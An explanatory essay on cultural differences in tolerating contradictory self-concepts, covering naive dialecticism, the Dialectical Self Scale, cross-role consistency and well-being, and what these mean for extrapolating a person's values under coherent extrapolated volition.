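# Cultural differences in tolerating a contradictory self, and what they mean for extrapolating a person's values

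## What do a contradictory self and a wholehearted self mean?

A self-concept is the set of beliefs a person holds about what they are like, such as being shy or good with children. Some self-concepts contain opposites. A person may call herself both outgoing and shy, and the contradiction may or may not bother her. Cross-cultural psychologists have asked whether East Asians hold such self-concepts more often than people in North America and Western Europe, and whether these self-concepts are harmful. The answers also matter for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal in artificial intelligence under which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they were, among other things, more the people they wished they were. The proposal has difficulty with someone who wishes to be two incompatible people. One tempting solution is to make the person undivided, but that may draw heavily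 on one culture's idea of a healthy self.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent self" can mean at least four things, all of which apply to Mina, an invented twenty-six-year-old. When a colleague asks what she is like, she says that she is both bold and timid. She argues with her friends but defers to her parents at their table. At school she hardly spoke, and she now thinks of that girl as someone she used to know. She wants to be independent, and she also wants to remain a dutiful daughter. This description could fit someone in Seoul or in Cleveland.

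Mina has a contradictory self-view because she calls herself both bold and timid, holding opposite descriptions of herself at once. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* (Zhang, Noels and colleagues, 2017) uses "internal consistency" for the reverse, the perception that one's overall sense of self is coherent and free of contradiction. Mina, too, is describing herself overall, not in a particular situation. To detect a contradictory self-view, a questionnaire has to offer "bold" and "timid" as separate items. On a single scale from one to the other, Mina would mark the middle, and so would a person who is neither.

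The difference between Mina among friends and Mina at home concerns cross-role consistency, which is how similar a person's trait ratings are from one role to another. (Some studies call this identity consistency or self-consistency.) In one study, Zhang and colleagues had Chinese Canadians rate themselves on 40 traits twice, once as they were with a Chinese Canadian friend and once as they were with a European Canadian friend, and then correlated each person's two lists. Suppose Mina rates only five traits on the same seven-point scale: talkative, bold, stubborn, obedient and kind. She gives herself 6, 6, 5, 2 and 6 with friends, and 3, 2, 2, 6 and 6 with her parents. The correlation is about −0.5, where two identical lists would give 1. The correlation depends on the pattern of the ratings and not on their overall level, so if Mina rated every trait one point lower at home, it would still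 be 1. A person can also have low cross-role consistency without a contradictory self-view. Mina could say that she is bold with friends and timid at home and see no paradox in it.

The example of the silent schoolgirl involves change over time. A researcher can ask whether Mina's descriptions of herself at sixteen and at twenty-six differ, or whether she thinks of herself as someone who changes, and the two answers may not agree. People don't ordinarily call growing up a contradiction. It looks inconsistent only to someone who expects a real self to stay the same.

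Mina's wishes differ in kind from her traits. "Bold" and "timid" are descriptions that can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas independence and dutifulness are ideals that she may or may not be able to live up to together. The two ideals are logically compatible, and plenty of people run their own lives and ring their mothers every evening. But they can conflict in particular decisions. Suppose a firm in another city offers Mina a job and her father wants her near. She wants both to go and to stay, which is an everyday conflict of desires. It reflects a deeper conflict between her higher-order desires, which are desires about her own desires. She wants to be someone who lets her father's wish settle the matter, and also someone who hears him out and leaves anyway. Ambivalence means being divided about what to want or whom to be, and it is called volitional ambivalence when the division reaches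 higher-order desires.

A person can have inconsistent traits without inconsistent wishes, and vice versa. Mina might accept that she is both bold and timid, and know exactly what kind of woman she wants to become. Her brother might have been timid with everyone since he was four, yet be torn over whether he should want to change. *The Dialectical Self* (2018), a review chapter on cross-cultural research, covers internal consistency, consistency across situations and stability over time, but does not list conflicting ideals.

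### Naive dialecticism

The usual reason for expecting culture to matter here goes back to Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999). They proposed that Chinese people commonly hold a set of mostly unstated beliefs about how the world works, which they called naive dialecticism. "Naive" means lay, as opposed to the systematic dialectic of philosophers.

One of these beliefs is that reality is a process of constant change, so the concepts people use to describe it have to be flexible too. Another is that contradiction is normal, because old and new, strong and weak, good and bad exist together in everything. Peng and Nisbett find this belief in the *Yi Jing*, the ancient Chinese *Book of Changes*, and in Laozi, the founder of Daoism, who held that people come to recognise ugliness by recognising beauty. The third is holism, the belief that nothing exists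 on its own and that a part has meaning only in relation to the whole, as a note does in a melody. These beliefs support one another. If everything keeps changing, contradiction is unavoidable, and if everything is changing and contradictory, there is little point in judging any part by itself.

Someone who thinks this way will find little to explain about Mina. She was quiet, she is now loud, and they expect her to be different again at fifty. They take it for granted that a bold person has some timidity, and they find it slightly odd to ask what Mina is like when she is with nobody in particular.

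Peng and Nisbett contrast these beliefs with three laws of logic on which, they argue, Western thought has largely rested since Aristotle. Under the law of identity, a thing is what it is, whatever the context. Under the law of noncontradiction, no statement is both true and false, and under the law of the excluded middle, every statement is one or the other. In their account, people who apply these laws to two conflicting claims tend to decide which one is right, a response Peng and Nisbett call differentiation. The dialectical response is to keep something of both claims and look for a middle way. People can also deny that the claims conflict, or distrust both. A differentiator who met Mina would want to know which Mina is the real one.

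The West also has dialectical traditions. Marx and Engels thought the world would always contain opposition. In their account, a thesis gives rise to an antithesis, and a synthesis resolves the contradiction, at least for a while, before becoming a new thesis. According to Peng and Nisbett, Western psychologists who study dialectical thinking as a mark of mature adulthood also assume that contradiction is a temporary state on the way to integration. Naive dialecticism has no step that resolves the opposites, so they can remain.

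"Contradiction" has a looser meaning here than in logic. Under Aristotle's law, a thing cannot both have and lack a property in the same respect at the same time, but Mina can be bold with friends and timid with her father without breaking it. Peng and Nisbett's example is just as loose. They write that a student is in many ways not a student, and people can agree with that without giving up logic, since a graduate student may also teach. The theory is more plausible as a claim about what people expect of the world and tolerate in it than as a claim about which logic they follow. Peng and Nisbett also concede that dividing Chinese thought into separate principles is undialectical, and that their principles may not cover all of it. They then tested the theory in five studies, on topics that included proverbs and social conflicts.

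People who apply these beliefs to themselves have a dialectical self, a self-concept that they see as contradictory and changeable. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* also includes holism in the definition, as a sense of connection with other people, material objects and the metaphysical realm. Change, contradiction and holism correspond to Mina's past, her opposite traits and her shifts between roles, but not to her ideals, because all three are beliefs about how things are. A person can hold all of them and still find it painful to want two different lives.

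### The healthy self as a consistent self

Much of twentieth-century Western psychology started from the opposite expectation. Suh (2002), in *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-being*, calls it a classic thesis that a consistent identity is a prerequisite of psychological well-being. This is a much stronger claim than that consistent people tend to be somewhat happier, because it implies that a person without a consistent identity cannot be well.

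The American psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose former students published his notes and lectures in 1945, four years after his death, held an extreme form of the thesis. Soffer (1999), in *Kelly and Lecky*, quotes Lecky explaining all psychological phenomena by "the single principle of unity or self-consistency". Lecky saw a personality as an organisation of values with the person's valuation of himself at the centre. The person resists a value that does not fit this centre, and is likely to reject it unless the whole system reorganises. Guilt arises when people's own behaviour violates their conception of themselves. If Mina thinks of herself as bold and then gives in to her father over the job, she will feel remorse, and will have to reinterpret what she did or punish herself for it. Lecky added that people aim at consistency with themselves rather than with the demands of society, and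 that once a person achieves unity of action "the social problem disappears". This is hard to believe in Mina's case, because her father would still want her at home.

Erik Erikson, the psychoanalyst who made the identity crisis famous, describes a sense of identity in *Identity, Psychosocial* (1968) as "a sense of sameness and continuity as an individual". Towards the end of adolescence, young people have to reconcile the identifications of childhood, some of which contradict one another, with new ideas of who they are and with choices of role that they cannot easily reverse. Erikson asks for a "hierarchical integration" of roles, not just a set that a person can play interchangeably. If this process goes badly, the result is prolonged identity confusion. But he also warned against what he called totalism, in which people secure an identity by radically excluding whatever seems alien to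 it. His example was the young Germans who became ruthless Nazis. He preferred a more inclusive wholeness. By that standard, a healthy Mina would presumably find an identity that includes the daughter instead of cutting the daughter out.

Sidney Jourard, an American psychologist who wrote about self-disclosure in the 1960s, thought that people who hide their real selves behind their roles lose touch with those selves, and that their health suffers as a result.

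The three men meant somewhat different things by consistency. Lecky was thinking of values that clash, Erikson of continuity through time and an order among roles, and Jourard of the distance between a role and the person playing it. A contented person who ticks both "bold" and "timid" on a questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence against them than she might seem. All three expected a self to hold together, and this expectation is not limited to clinicians. According to a chapter in the second edition of the *Handbook of Self and Identity*, the assumption that the self is stable is central to both everyday and scientific theories of it, and people's feeling that they know themselves rests partly on that assumption. The chapter adds that the assumptions behind this feeling are often faulty.

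### Wholeheartedness and extrapolated volition

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "wholeheartedness" to mean standing undividedly behind some of one's desires, even if contrary desires remain. A wholehearted Mina who takes the job may still long for home every Sunday, but she no longer wonders whether to side with that desire. She could equally be wholehearted about staying. She doesn't have to be bold in all company, or the same at forty as at sixteen, because wholeheartedness only requires that she not be ambivalent about whom to be. Philosophers have traditionally preferred inner harmony to discord, though some had come to prefer discord by the time of *The Divided Self* (1990), a Yale dissertation on the subject.

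Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should try to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what people decide from their volition, which is what they can be said to want. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B. An AI built on CEV would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were", and it would act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrates the last condition with a Fred who decides to murder Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, and Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

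Fred's hopes for himself are consistent, but Mina is torn between becoming more independent and becoming more dutiful. An AI that extrapolates her in either direction has favoured one of her ideals over the other. Yudkowsky knew that people can be uncertain what kind of person they would like to be, and he called self-contradiction in what a person would want "muddle". He also asked that the AI extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but this helps only if Mina is not divided about that as well. There still seems to be no extrapolation norm for her case, meaning a rule for deciding which idealised version of a person counts as speaking for them.

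Wholeheartedness is a candidate for that rule. Under it, the version of Mina who speaks for her would stand undividedly behind what she wants. Yudkowsky's text never mentions wholeheartedness, so this is a suggestion for filling a gap in CEV, and CEV's supporters can reject it. But if Mina's ideals conflict, should her idealised self be one who no longer feels the conflict? Lecky would probably have readily said yes. Someone who grew up expecting opposites to coexist might say that a Mina without the conflict is a different woman, and that the real Mina never asked to become her. Frankfurt's notion is milder, since the idealised Mina could still feel both pulls as long as she no longer doubted where she stood, though even that may be more than the actual Mina wants.

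## Do East Asian samples describe themselves in more contradictory ways?

On average they do, though the size of the difference depends a lot on what researchers count as a contradiction. Some studies look for opposites in what people freely write about themselves. Others ask people to rate themselves on opposite traits, or compare how they describe themselves in different company. Researchers have also given one questionnaire, the Dialectical Self Scale, to students in a wide range of countries, and the scores do not divide neatly between East and West.

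### Opposites in people's own words

*The Dialectical Self-Concept* (Spencer-Rodgers, Boucher and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies of contradiction in how people see themselves. In the first, 95 Chinese and 97 Euro-American students wrote statements about themselves, and the researchers classed 17.4% of the Chinese students' statements as contradictory, compared with 4.9% of the Euro-Americans'.

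Statements that began "I am not..." account for 10.4 of the 12.5 percentage points between the two samples. They made up 12.7% of everything the Chinese students wrote and 2.3% of what the Euro-Americans wrote. Without them, the share of contradictory statements falls to 4.7% and 2.6%, or about one in each Chinese list of twenty statements and one in every two American lists.

There seems little reason to count "I am not lazy" as a contradiction. It is consistent with "I am hard-working", and would conflict with the rest of the list only if the writer had also called herself lazy. Negations could still be a sign that opposites come to mind easily. A person has to think of boldness to write "I am not bold", and people who expect everything to come with its opposite may well think of both ends of a trait whenever they think of one. But a contradictory self-view requires believing that both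 opposites are true of oneself, not just thinking of them. Negations may also be common for other reasons. "I am not very clever" is a modest thing to write, and languages may differ in how natural it sounds to describe a person by what she isn't.

The remaining difference, 4.7% against 2.6%, is in statements closer to what most readers would think of as a contradictory self-view. It is in the predicted direction, but such statements were rare in both groups.

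### Ratings on opposite traits

Someone who writes freely may never mention both ends of a trait, even if she would agree with both. The second study therefore had people rate themselves on opposite traits separately, and turned each pair of ratings into an inconsistency score:

inconsistency = (2S + 1) / (S + L + 2)

S is the smaller of the two ratings and L is the larger. Someone who rates herself 2 for timid and 6 for bold scores 5/10, or 0.50. If her ratings were 4 and 5, she would score 9/11, or 0.82. The closer the two ratings are, the higher the score. East Asian participants (Chinese and Japanese) scored higher than Euro-Americans.

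Awkwardly, the formula can give a high contradiction score to someone who doesn't affirm both traits. Suppose Mina rates herself 6 for bold and 5 for timid on a seven-point scale. She affirms both traits and scores 11/13, or 0.85. A colleague who has never thought much about the matter marks the midpoint, 4, for both and scores 9/10, or 0.90, so he counts as more contradictory than Mina. A man who says he is neither bold nor timid, and marks 1 for each, scores 0.75, well above the 0.50 of the woman who marked 2 and 6.

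A high score means that a person rated themselves about the same on both ends of a trait. Some of those people see themselves as full of opposites and others see themselves as middling, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. If one group of students prefers the middle of a rating scale, its average inconsistency score will be higher even if its members don't feel more contradictory. The score is still informative, because people who are sure they are bold and not timid will get low scores, and those people seem to be more common in the American samples.

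Another study in the 2009 series found that East Asians had more inconsistent implicit self-beliefs, which psychologists infer from how people perform on a task rather than by asking them.

Choi and Choi (2002), in *Culture and Self-Concept Flexibility*, had already compared Koreans with Americans and found that the Koreans' beliefs about themselves were less consistent. Korean participants were more likely to come across as outgoing but somewhat shy. Most people who describe themselves this way, with a "somewhat", are probably qualifying a trait rather than reporting a paradox. The qualified description may also be more accurate, since few people are outgoing in every respect.

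### Ambivalent self-esteem

Many East Asian samples report lower self-esteem than Western ones. In *Dialectical Self-Esteem and East-West Psychological Well-Being*, Spencer-Rodgers, Peng and colleagues (2004) asked whether part of this difference reflects mixed feelings about the self. This is possible because of how self-esteem questionnaires are scored. A typical one contains favourable statements, such as being satisfied with oneself, and unfavourable ones, such as feeling useless at times. The researcher reverses the answers to the unfavourable statements, then averages all the answers. If Mina gives every statement 4 out of 5, her reversed answers become 2s and her average is 3. Her colleague gives every statement 3 and also averages 3. They get the same score even though Mina thinks both well and badly of herself and her colleague has no strong view.

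The researchers therefore measured ambivalence, the degree to which people evaluated themselves both favourably and unfavourably. In their first study, Mainland Chinese and Asian Americans were more ambivalent than Western participants on a traditional self-esteem measure. In the second, they found the same difference in what people spontaneously wrote about themselves. The Asian American result makes translation a less likely explanation, at least for that group.

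The third study used the Dialectical Self Scale, on which people rate their agreement with 32 statements from 1 to 7. A higher average score means a more dialectical self. One statement is "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other". Another is "If there are two opposing sides to an argument, they cannot both be right", where disagreement raises the score. Scores mediated the cultural differences in self-esteem and well-being, meaning that the differences shrank once the analysis accounted for dialecticism. This fits the theory, but it is weaker support than it might sound. Whether people say they contradict themselves is fairly close to whether they say they feel two ways about themselves, so the two would probably go together under almost any theory.

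The second sample statement is about arguments, not the self. Mina could think that both sides of most arguments have a point and still have an entirely settled idea of what she is like. The scale mixes general beliefs about contradiction with beliefs about oneself, so a high score can come from either.

The fourth study is harder to reconcile with the idea that a dialectical self is just a different and equally comfortable way to be. The researchers primed naive dialecticism, meaning they brought its ideas to people's minds before taking measurements, and found that more dialecticism went with worse psychological adjustment. Thinking about contradiction may unsettle people. But people score well on adjustment questionnaires mostly by agreeing with cheerful statements and rejecting gloomy ones. Someone who has just been thinking that everything has two sides may give more mixed answers, and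 so score lower, without feeling any worse. The effect of a short prime is also weak evidence about people who have expected contradiction since childhood, and many priming effects from the same period have failed to replicate.

*Cultural Differences in Attitudes Toward Action and Inaction* (Zell, Su and colleagues, 2013) reports a related finding from a much larger sample of 3,797 students in 19 countries and territories. Their scores on the Dialectical Self Scale correlated at 0.36 with neuroticism, the tendency to be moody and easily upset. With a correlation of that size, many calm people can still score high on the scale. But it also suggests that some people score high because their moods really do swing, so they are describing themselves accurately when they say they are changeable.

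### The self in different company

*The Dialectical Self* attributes both Mina's opposite traits and the differences between how she is with friends and with her parents to naive dialecticism. But those differences could just as easily come from living in a society where people pay close attention to whom they are with.

Kanagawa and colleagues (2001), in *Who am I?*, expected the self-concepts of Japanese students to vary more with the situation than those of American students, because Japanese culture puts more weight on relations with others. Students described themselves in one of several settings, such as alone, beside another student or in the presence of a professor. The setting affected the Japanese students' descriptions more, both in what they mentioned and in how favourably they described themselves. Since each student wrote in only one setting, the study compares groups of students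 and does not show how any one student's self-description changes between settings.

English and Chen (2007), in *Culture and Self-Concept Stability*, compared how Asian Americans and European Americans described themselves in several relationships. The Asian Americans' descriptions varied more from one relationship to another, but within any one relationship they were stable over time. An Asian American student who described herself as quiet with her mother and loud with her friends would still describe herself that way some weeks later.

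If Mina gave a different answer each time someone asked what she was like with her father, we might fairly wonder whether she had a settled idea of herself. But if she is reliably deferential with him and reliably argumentative with her friends, then she knows quite well what she is like with each of them. We cannot tell from low cross-role consistency alone whether a person's behaviour in each role is steady or haphazard. Several studies have found lower average cross-role consistency in East Asian samples, and English and Chen's result is a reason not to read those averages as a sign of confusion.

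### The Dialectical Self Scale around the world

Nearly all the studies so far compare one or two East Asian groups with Americans. Two groups differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters or whether the Americans are the unusual ones.

*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Spencer-Rodgers, Major-Siciliano and colleagues, 2026) pooled 139 studies that used the Dialectical Self Scale, with 23,629 participants from 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong ranked highest, while several Latin American and European countries ranked much lower (Setionago, 2026, *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*). Many English-speaking Western countries scored closer to the middle of the scale, and Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia were among the low scorers (UC Santa Barbara, *Culture plays key role in people comfortable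 with contradiction and change*). Within multicultural societies, people of Asian descent tended to score higher than other groups.

Samples from the United States and Britain do not give the least contradictory self-descriptions, although they should if East Asians simply tolerate contradiction and Westerners insist on consistency. The theory of naive dialecticism explains why East Asian self-descriptions might be more contradictory, but it explains much less well why a student in Guatemala City would describe herself in less contradictory terms than a student in Cardiff.

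The 2006–2008 survey by Zell and colleagues gives a better idea of how far apart the countries are. The table below shows 12 of its 19 samples. The last column gives the correlation between students' attitudes to action and their attitudes to inaction, which concerns contradiction outside the self.

| Sample | Language | Students | Mean score (1 to 7) | Action and inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
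| Hong Kong | Chinese | 155 | 4.20 | 0.56 |
| Japan | Japanese | 172 | 4.19 | 0.50 |
| China | Chinese | 288 | 4.11 | 0.61 |
| Singapore | English | 306 | 3.93 | 0.13 |
| England | English | 40 | 3.92 | 0.14 |
| Norway | Norwegian | 53 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| Philippines | English | 150 | 3.80 | −0.10 |
| Spain | Spanish | 179 | 3.61 | 0.03 |
| United States | English | 237 | 3.54 | 0.16 |
| Colombia | Spanish | 196 | 3.52 | −0.23 |
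| Turkey | Turkish | 382 | 3.43 | −0.31 |
| Guatemala | Spanish | 179 | 3.31 | −0.19 |

All of these averages are close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. On average, the Hong Kong students barely agreed that they were contradictory and changeable, and the Guatemalans mildly disagreed. The Chinese and American averages differ by 0.57 points, as if the average Chinese student had answered one point higher than the average American on about 18 of the 32 statements. That difference is real, but many Americans could still score higher than many Chinese. In the UC Santa Barbara report, Spencer-Rodgers also stresses that individuals differ widely within every culture.

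The four East Asian samples score highest, but Singapore scores only a hundredth of a point above England. The English sample was 40 students, nine in ten of them women, so its exact position means little. Even so, England's score is closer to China's than to that of the United States.

Language differences also make the averages harder to compare. The samples from Singapore, England, the Philippines and the United States all used the English version, and Singapore, the East Asian sample among them, hardly stands out. All five Latin American samples answered in Spanish, with averages from 3.31 to 3.63, and Spain's average was 3.61. The low scores could therefore reflect something about Latin America, something shared across the Spanish-speaking world, or how the statements read in Spanish. Zell and colleagues found that the scale had a similar statistical structure in all 19 samples. This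 suggests that the statements relate to one another in similar ways across samples, but it is weaker evidence that a 4 in Spanish expresses the same degree of agreement as a 4 in Chinese.

The column on action and inaction offers some evidence from outside the scale. Zell and colleagues asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "action is good" and "inaction is good". In Turkey, students who thought better of action tended to think worse of inaction, while in China, students who thought better of one also tended to think better of the other. Across the 19 samples, countries with higher scores on the Dialectical Self Scale tended to have a more positive correlation between the two attitudes, even after the researchers controlled for national wealth, individualism, neuroticism and response style. The national differences that the scale picks up are therefore not confined to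 how people talk about themselves. Singapore is again the exception, with a correlation below the American one.

### What goes with a dialectical self?

The data do not support the common view that collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, explains East Asian self-descriptions, at least on the Dialectical Self Scale. The reasoning behind that view is that a woman who sees herself mainly as a daughter, a friend and a colleague would naturally see herself as several different people. But across Zell and colleagues' 3,797 students, the correlation between dialecticism and a measure of individualism and collectivism was 0.01. The 2026 meta-analysis also found no link between the two when it compared countries. Finding the same result among students and across countries is fairly convincing, and it fits the low scores in Latin America, which psychologists usually regard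 as collectivist.

In the meta-analysis, countries with stronger Buddhist traditions and a history of rice farming tended to score higher, while economic development, education and globalisation were only weakly related to the scores. The correlation with rice is weak evidence that rice farming itself matters. The highest-scoring countries are neighbours that share rice, Buddhism, Confucian schooling and a long history of cultural borrowing, and with only 28 countries in the analysis, almost anything East Asian countries have in common will correlate with the scores. The rice result is also odd because researchers usually use rice farming to explain why some societies are more interdependent, and interdependence is close to collectivism, which turned out not to matter.

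The meta-analysis found little sign of change over two decades. Neither the year of data collection nor the average age of the participants explained differences between studies from the same country. The researchers conclude that dialecticism is "a deeply rooted, stable, and core cultural mindset". Twenty years is a short time over which to judge the stability of a mindset that supposedly goes back to Laozi, and many countries contributed only one or a few studies, which makes it hard to detect a trend in them. Still, a sharp decline across East Asia would probably have shown up, and South Korea and China changed a great deal in those years.

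Most of the participants were students at urban universities, and the meta-analysis had little data from Africa or South Asia. Students are easier to compare across countries because they are similar in age and education. But they are at an age when people are still working out who they are, and a 20-year-old in Seoul and her grandmother in the countryside may describe themselves very differently.

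### Consistency as one part of selfhood

Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) looked beyond students and covered many more places. *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy* aimed to replace the familiar contrast between independent Western selves and interdependent Eastern ones. Their first study, of teenagers in 16 nations, suggested seven separate ways a person can be more independent or more interdependent. One runs from consistency to variability across situations. Others include whether people rely on themselves or on others, and whether they speak their minds or keep the peace. The researchers then tested the seven dimensions with 7,279 non-student adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

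Participants rated how well statements described them, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("exactly"). One statement on consistency was "You behave the same way at home and in public", and another said the opposite, that the person is very different in the two places. These statements bear directly on how Mina behaves at her two dinner tables, but not on whether she thinks of herself as both bold and timid. The method would tend to hide a contradictory self-view, because the statistical model treats a general tendency to agree with both kinds of statement as an answering habit and separates it from the result. A dialectical thinker who sincerely felt that both statements described her would therefore look the same as someone who agrees with everything.

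Cultures that valued one form of independence, such as consistency, did not necessarily value others, such as self-reliance or self-expression. Across the 55 groups, almost half of the correlations between the seven dimensions were negative. A culture can, for example, expect people to be the same in every situation and also expect them to be closely bound to their families.

According to the summary in *Neither Eastern nor Western*, by Uskul, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, Middle Eastern samples showed this combination. They put relatively more weight than samples from other regions on consistency and self-reliance, but also on connection to others and openness to their influence. South and East Asian samples leaned towards variability, as well as similarity and harmony. A version of Mina who grew up in Beirut might ask her father about the job and take his answer to heart, and still pride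 herself on being the same woman with him as with her friends.

Uskul and colleagues followed this up by comparing Mediterranean participants (from Spain, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Lebanon, Egypt and the Greek and Turkish communities of Cyprus) with participants from Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States. The Mediterranean participants described themselves as more consistent than the East Asians, as expected, but also as more consistent than the British and Americans. The researchers connect the wider pattern with honour. In their account, a person's worth in an honour culture depends on both her own estimate of herself and her reputation, and she has to assert and defend that worth in front of other people. They do not claim that honour explains consistency in particular, but it could plausibly do so, since a reputation is hard to keep if one behaves differently with different people.

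The two sets of results roughly agree, even though the Dialectical Self Scale measures something else and Zell and colleagues' samples were students from ten or more years earlier. Turkey (3.43) and Italy (3.48) scored below both the United States (3.54) and England (3.92), so their students described themselves in less contradictory and changeable terms. Spain (3.61) scored slightly above the United States.

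## Does a consistent identity matter less for well-being outside the West?

People in Seoul may often describe themselves one way with their parents and another way with their friends, and still be unhappy about it, so how common this variation is doesn't show how it relates to well-being. In American samples, people whose self-descriptions vary more from role to role also report more anxiety and depression, lower self-esteem and less satisfaction with life. Cultural psychologists expected this association to be weaker in East Asia, where people highly value adapting to the situation. Most of the studies find that it is, but the association seldom disappears, and the difference between countries is clearer for meaning in life than for mood.

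### Measuring consistency across roles

Researchers usually compare more than two roles, so the grid below adds a third role for Mina and includes her brother, who is timid with everyone. The ratings are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Trait | Mina, friends | Mina, parents | Mina, work | Brother, friends | Brother, parents | Brother, work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
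| Bold | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stubborn | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Obedient | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Kind | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The best-known index is the average of the correlations between each pair of a person's columns. Mina's correlations are −0.49 for friends and parents, 0.35 for friends and work, and 0.32 for parents and work, which average 0.06. Her brother's average is 0.96.

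Other researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the columns. The index is the share of variance that this pattern, called the first component, explains. With three roles, the lowest possible share is 33%, which is what three unrelated columns would give. The brother's share is 97% and Mina's is 50%.

Locke (2006), in *What Predicts Well-Being*, treats the two indices as equivalent. For a person with n roles and an average correlation of r, Locke gives the size of the first component as 1 + r(n − 1), and dividing by n gives its share of the variance. This produces the correct 97% for the brother, but 37% instead of 50% for Mina. The formula is exact only when each role is equally closely related to the rest, and Mina's behaviour with her parents is nearly the reverse of her behaviour with her friends. Her first component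 is mostly that contrast, so the index based on it partly counts her reliably opposite behaviour as consistency. This probably matters little in practice, because most people's roles correlate positively.

One can also measure consistency without correlations by taking the standard deviation of each trait's ratings across the roles, which measures how far they spread around their average. Averaged over the five traits, this spread is 1.54 points for Mina and 0.58 for her brother, and a lower number means more consistency. Unlike a correlation, this index also depends on the overall level of the ratings in each role. If Mina rated every trait one point lower at home, her average spread would rise to 1.75.

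Researchers can calculate all of these numbers without asking Mina whether she minds being different at home.

### A consistent self or a favourable one?

A person who is consistent across situations may find that continuity reassuring, and other people know what to expect from her. But she may also be slow to adapt to a new situation, and if she has only one way of seeing herself, a humiliation at work can hurt how she sees herself at home too. Locke reviewed eight studies, nearly all with Western samples, in which people rated themselves on 16 to 60 traits in three to eight situations. In every study, more consistent people reported better mental or physical well-being.

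Locke suspected that the correlations partly measured how well people think of themselves. Lists of traits contain many flattering and unflattering words. Most people say that most of the flattering words describe them and most of the unflattering ones don't, and someone who does this in every role gets a high correlation. Someone who did the reverse in every role would also get one, but such people are rare. In an ordinary sample, the people with the highest consistency scores therefore tend to be those who think well of themselves in every role.

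To test this, Locke asked 131 college students whether each of 20 traits, half desirable and half undesirable, described them when they were with men and women they knew well and with men and women they did not. Consistency across these situations correlated at 0.46 with self-worth, which combined high self-esteem with few symptoms of depression. But once Locke controlled for how favourably the students described themselves, the correlation fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Students who consistently reported the same faults across situations had lower self-worth. If consistency were good for people in itself, being boastful with everyone should be healthier than being boastful only with strangers.

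Controlling for favourable self-description is a severe test, however, because calling oneself tactful and self-disciplined is already close to having high self-esteem. The control therefore removes part of what the study was meant to explain. When Locke used only the desirable traits, consistency still correlated with self-worth at 0.40. (This excludes 22 students who claimed every desirable trait in at least one situation, because a correlation is undefined when one variable doesn't vary.) Having the same good qualities in every situation probably has some benefit, but the raw correlations in the Western literature likely overstate how much consistency itself has to do with well-being.

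### Koreans and Americans

Suh tested the classic thesis that people need a consistent identity to be well. Students in the United States and South Korea rated themselves on 20 traits, first in general and then in five roles. The Koreans' ratings varied more from role to role. Among the Koreans, consistency was also less strongly linked to higher subjective well-being, which is roughly how satisfied people are with their lives and how good they feel.

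Suh also asked people who knew the students what they thought of them. In the United States, acquaintances judged consistent students to be more likeable and more socially skilled, but in Korea consistency made no such difference. This suggests one way culture could affect the link between consistency and well-being. If Mina lived in Cleveland and her friends saw her meekly agreeing with her father, they might think less of her, and she might come to think less of herself. In Seoul, her friends might think she knows how to behave in front of her father. In another study in the same article, Suh found that people with more consistent self-views were more assertive and less affected by other people's perspectives. People may well admire these qualities more in one country than in the other.

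The judgements came from people who already knew the students, so it is hard to say what they were responding to. An American who is warm and reliable in every role will get a high consistency score, but her friends may rate her well because they like warm and reliable people. *The effect of identity consistency on likeability* (2003), a manuscript from De La Salle University in the Philippines, reports a study that avoids this problem by using invented people. Participants read a description of someone with either a consistent or an inconsistent identity, and they liked the two about equally. That fits the Korean result, but no American group read the same descriptions, so we cannot tell whether culture affected the result.

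The main study in Suh's 1999 dissertation, which has the same title as the article, had 123 Korean and 84 American students, with one friend and one family member reporting on each. Samples of that size can distinguish two correlations only if they are fairly far apart. For example, the difference between hypothetical correlations of 0.45 among the Americans and 0.20 among the Koreans would be right on the edge of statistical significance. A significant difference in such a study may well be real, but its size is quite uncertain, and the next study will often find a smaller one. The dissertation also reports a similar, weaker pattern between American men and American women, so nationality is probably not the only reason consistency matters more to some people than to others.

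### Japan against the rest

Suh's results could come from East Asian ideas about contradiction or from the collectivism that Korea shares with much of the world. Church, Anderson-Harumi and colleagues (2008), in *Culture, Cross-Role Consistency, and Adjustment*, tried to separate these explanations by studying students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, the Philippines, Malaysia and Japan. If collectivism makes people less consistent, the Mexican, Filipino, Malaysian and Japanese students should all have scored lower on consistency than the Americans and Australians.

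Only the Japanese students described themselves less consistently across roles than the Americans did. The average correlation between roles was 0.52 in Japan, 0.65 in the United States and 0.68 in the Philippines. Filipino students described themselves slightly more consistently than Americans, even though psychologists usually class the Philippines as collectivist. The Japanese correlation is still well above zero, so a Japanese student who is more talkative than stubborn with her friends will usually be more talkative than stubborn with her parents too.

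Zhang and colleagues found a gap of similar size within Canada. Consistency across roles averaged 0.47 among Canadians of East Asian descent, 0.61 among those of European descent and 0.64 among Latino Canadians. Individuals typically differed from their group's average by about 0.25, which means many of the East Asian Canadians were more consistent than the typical European Canadian.

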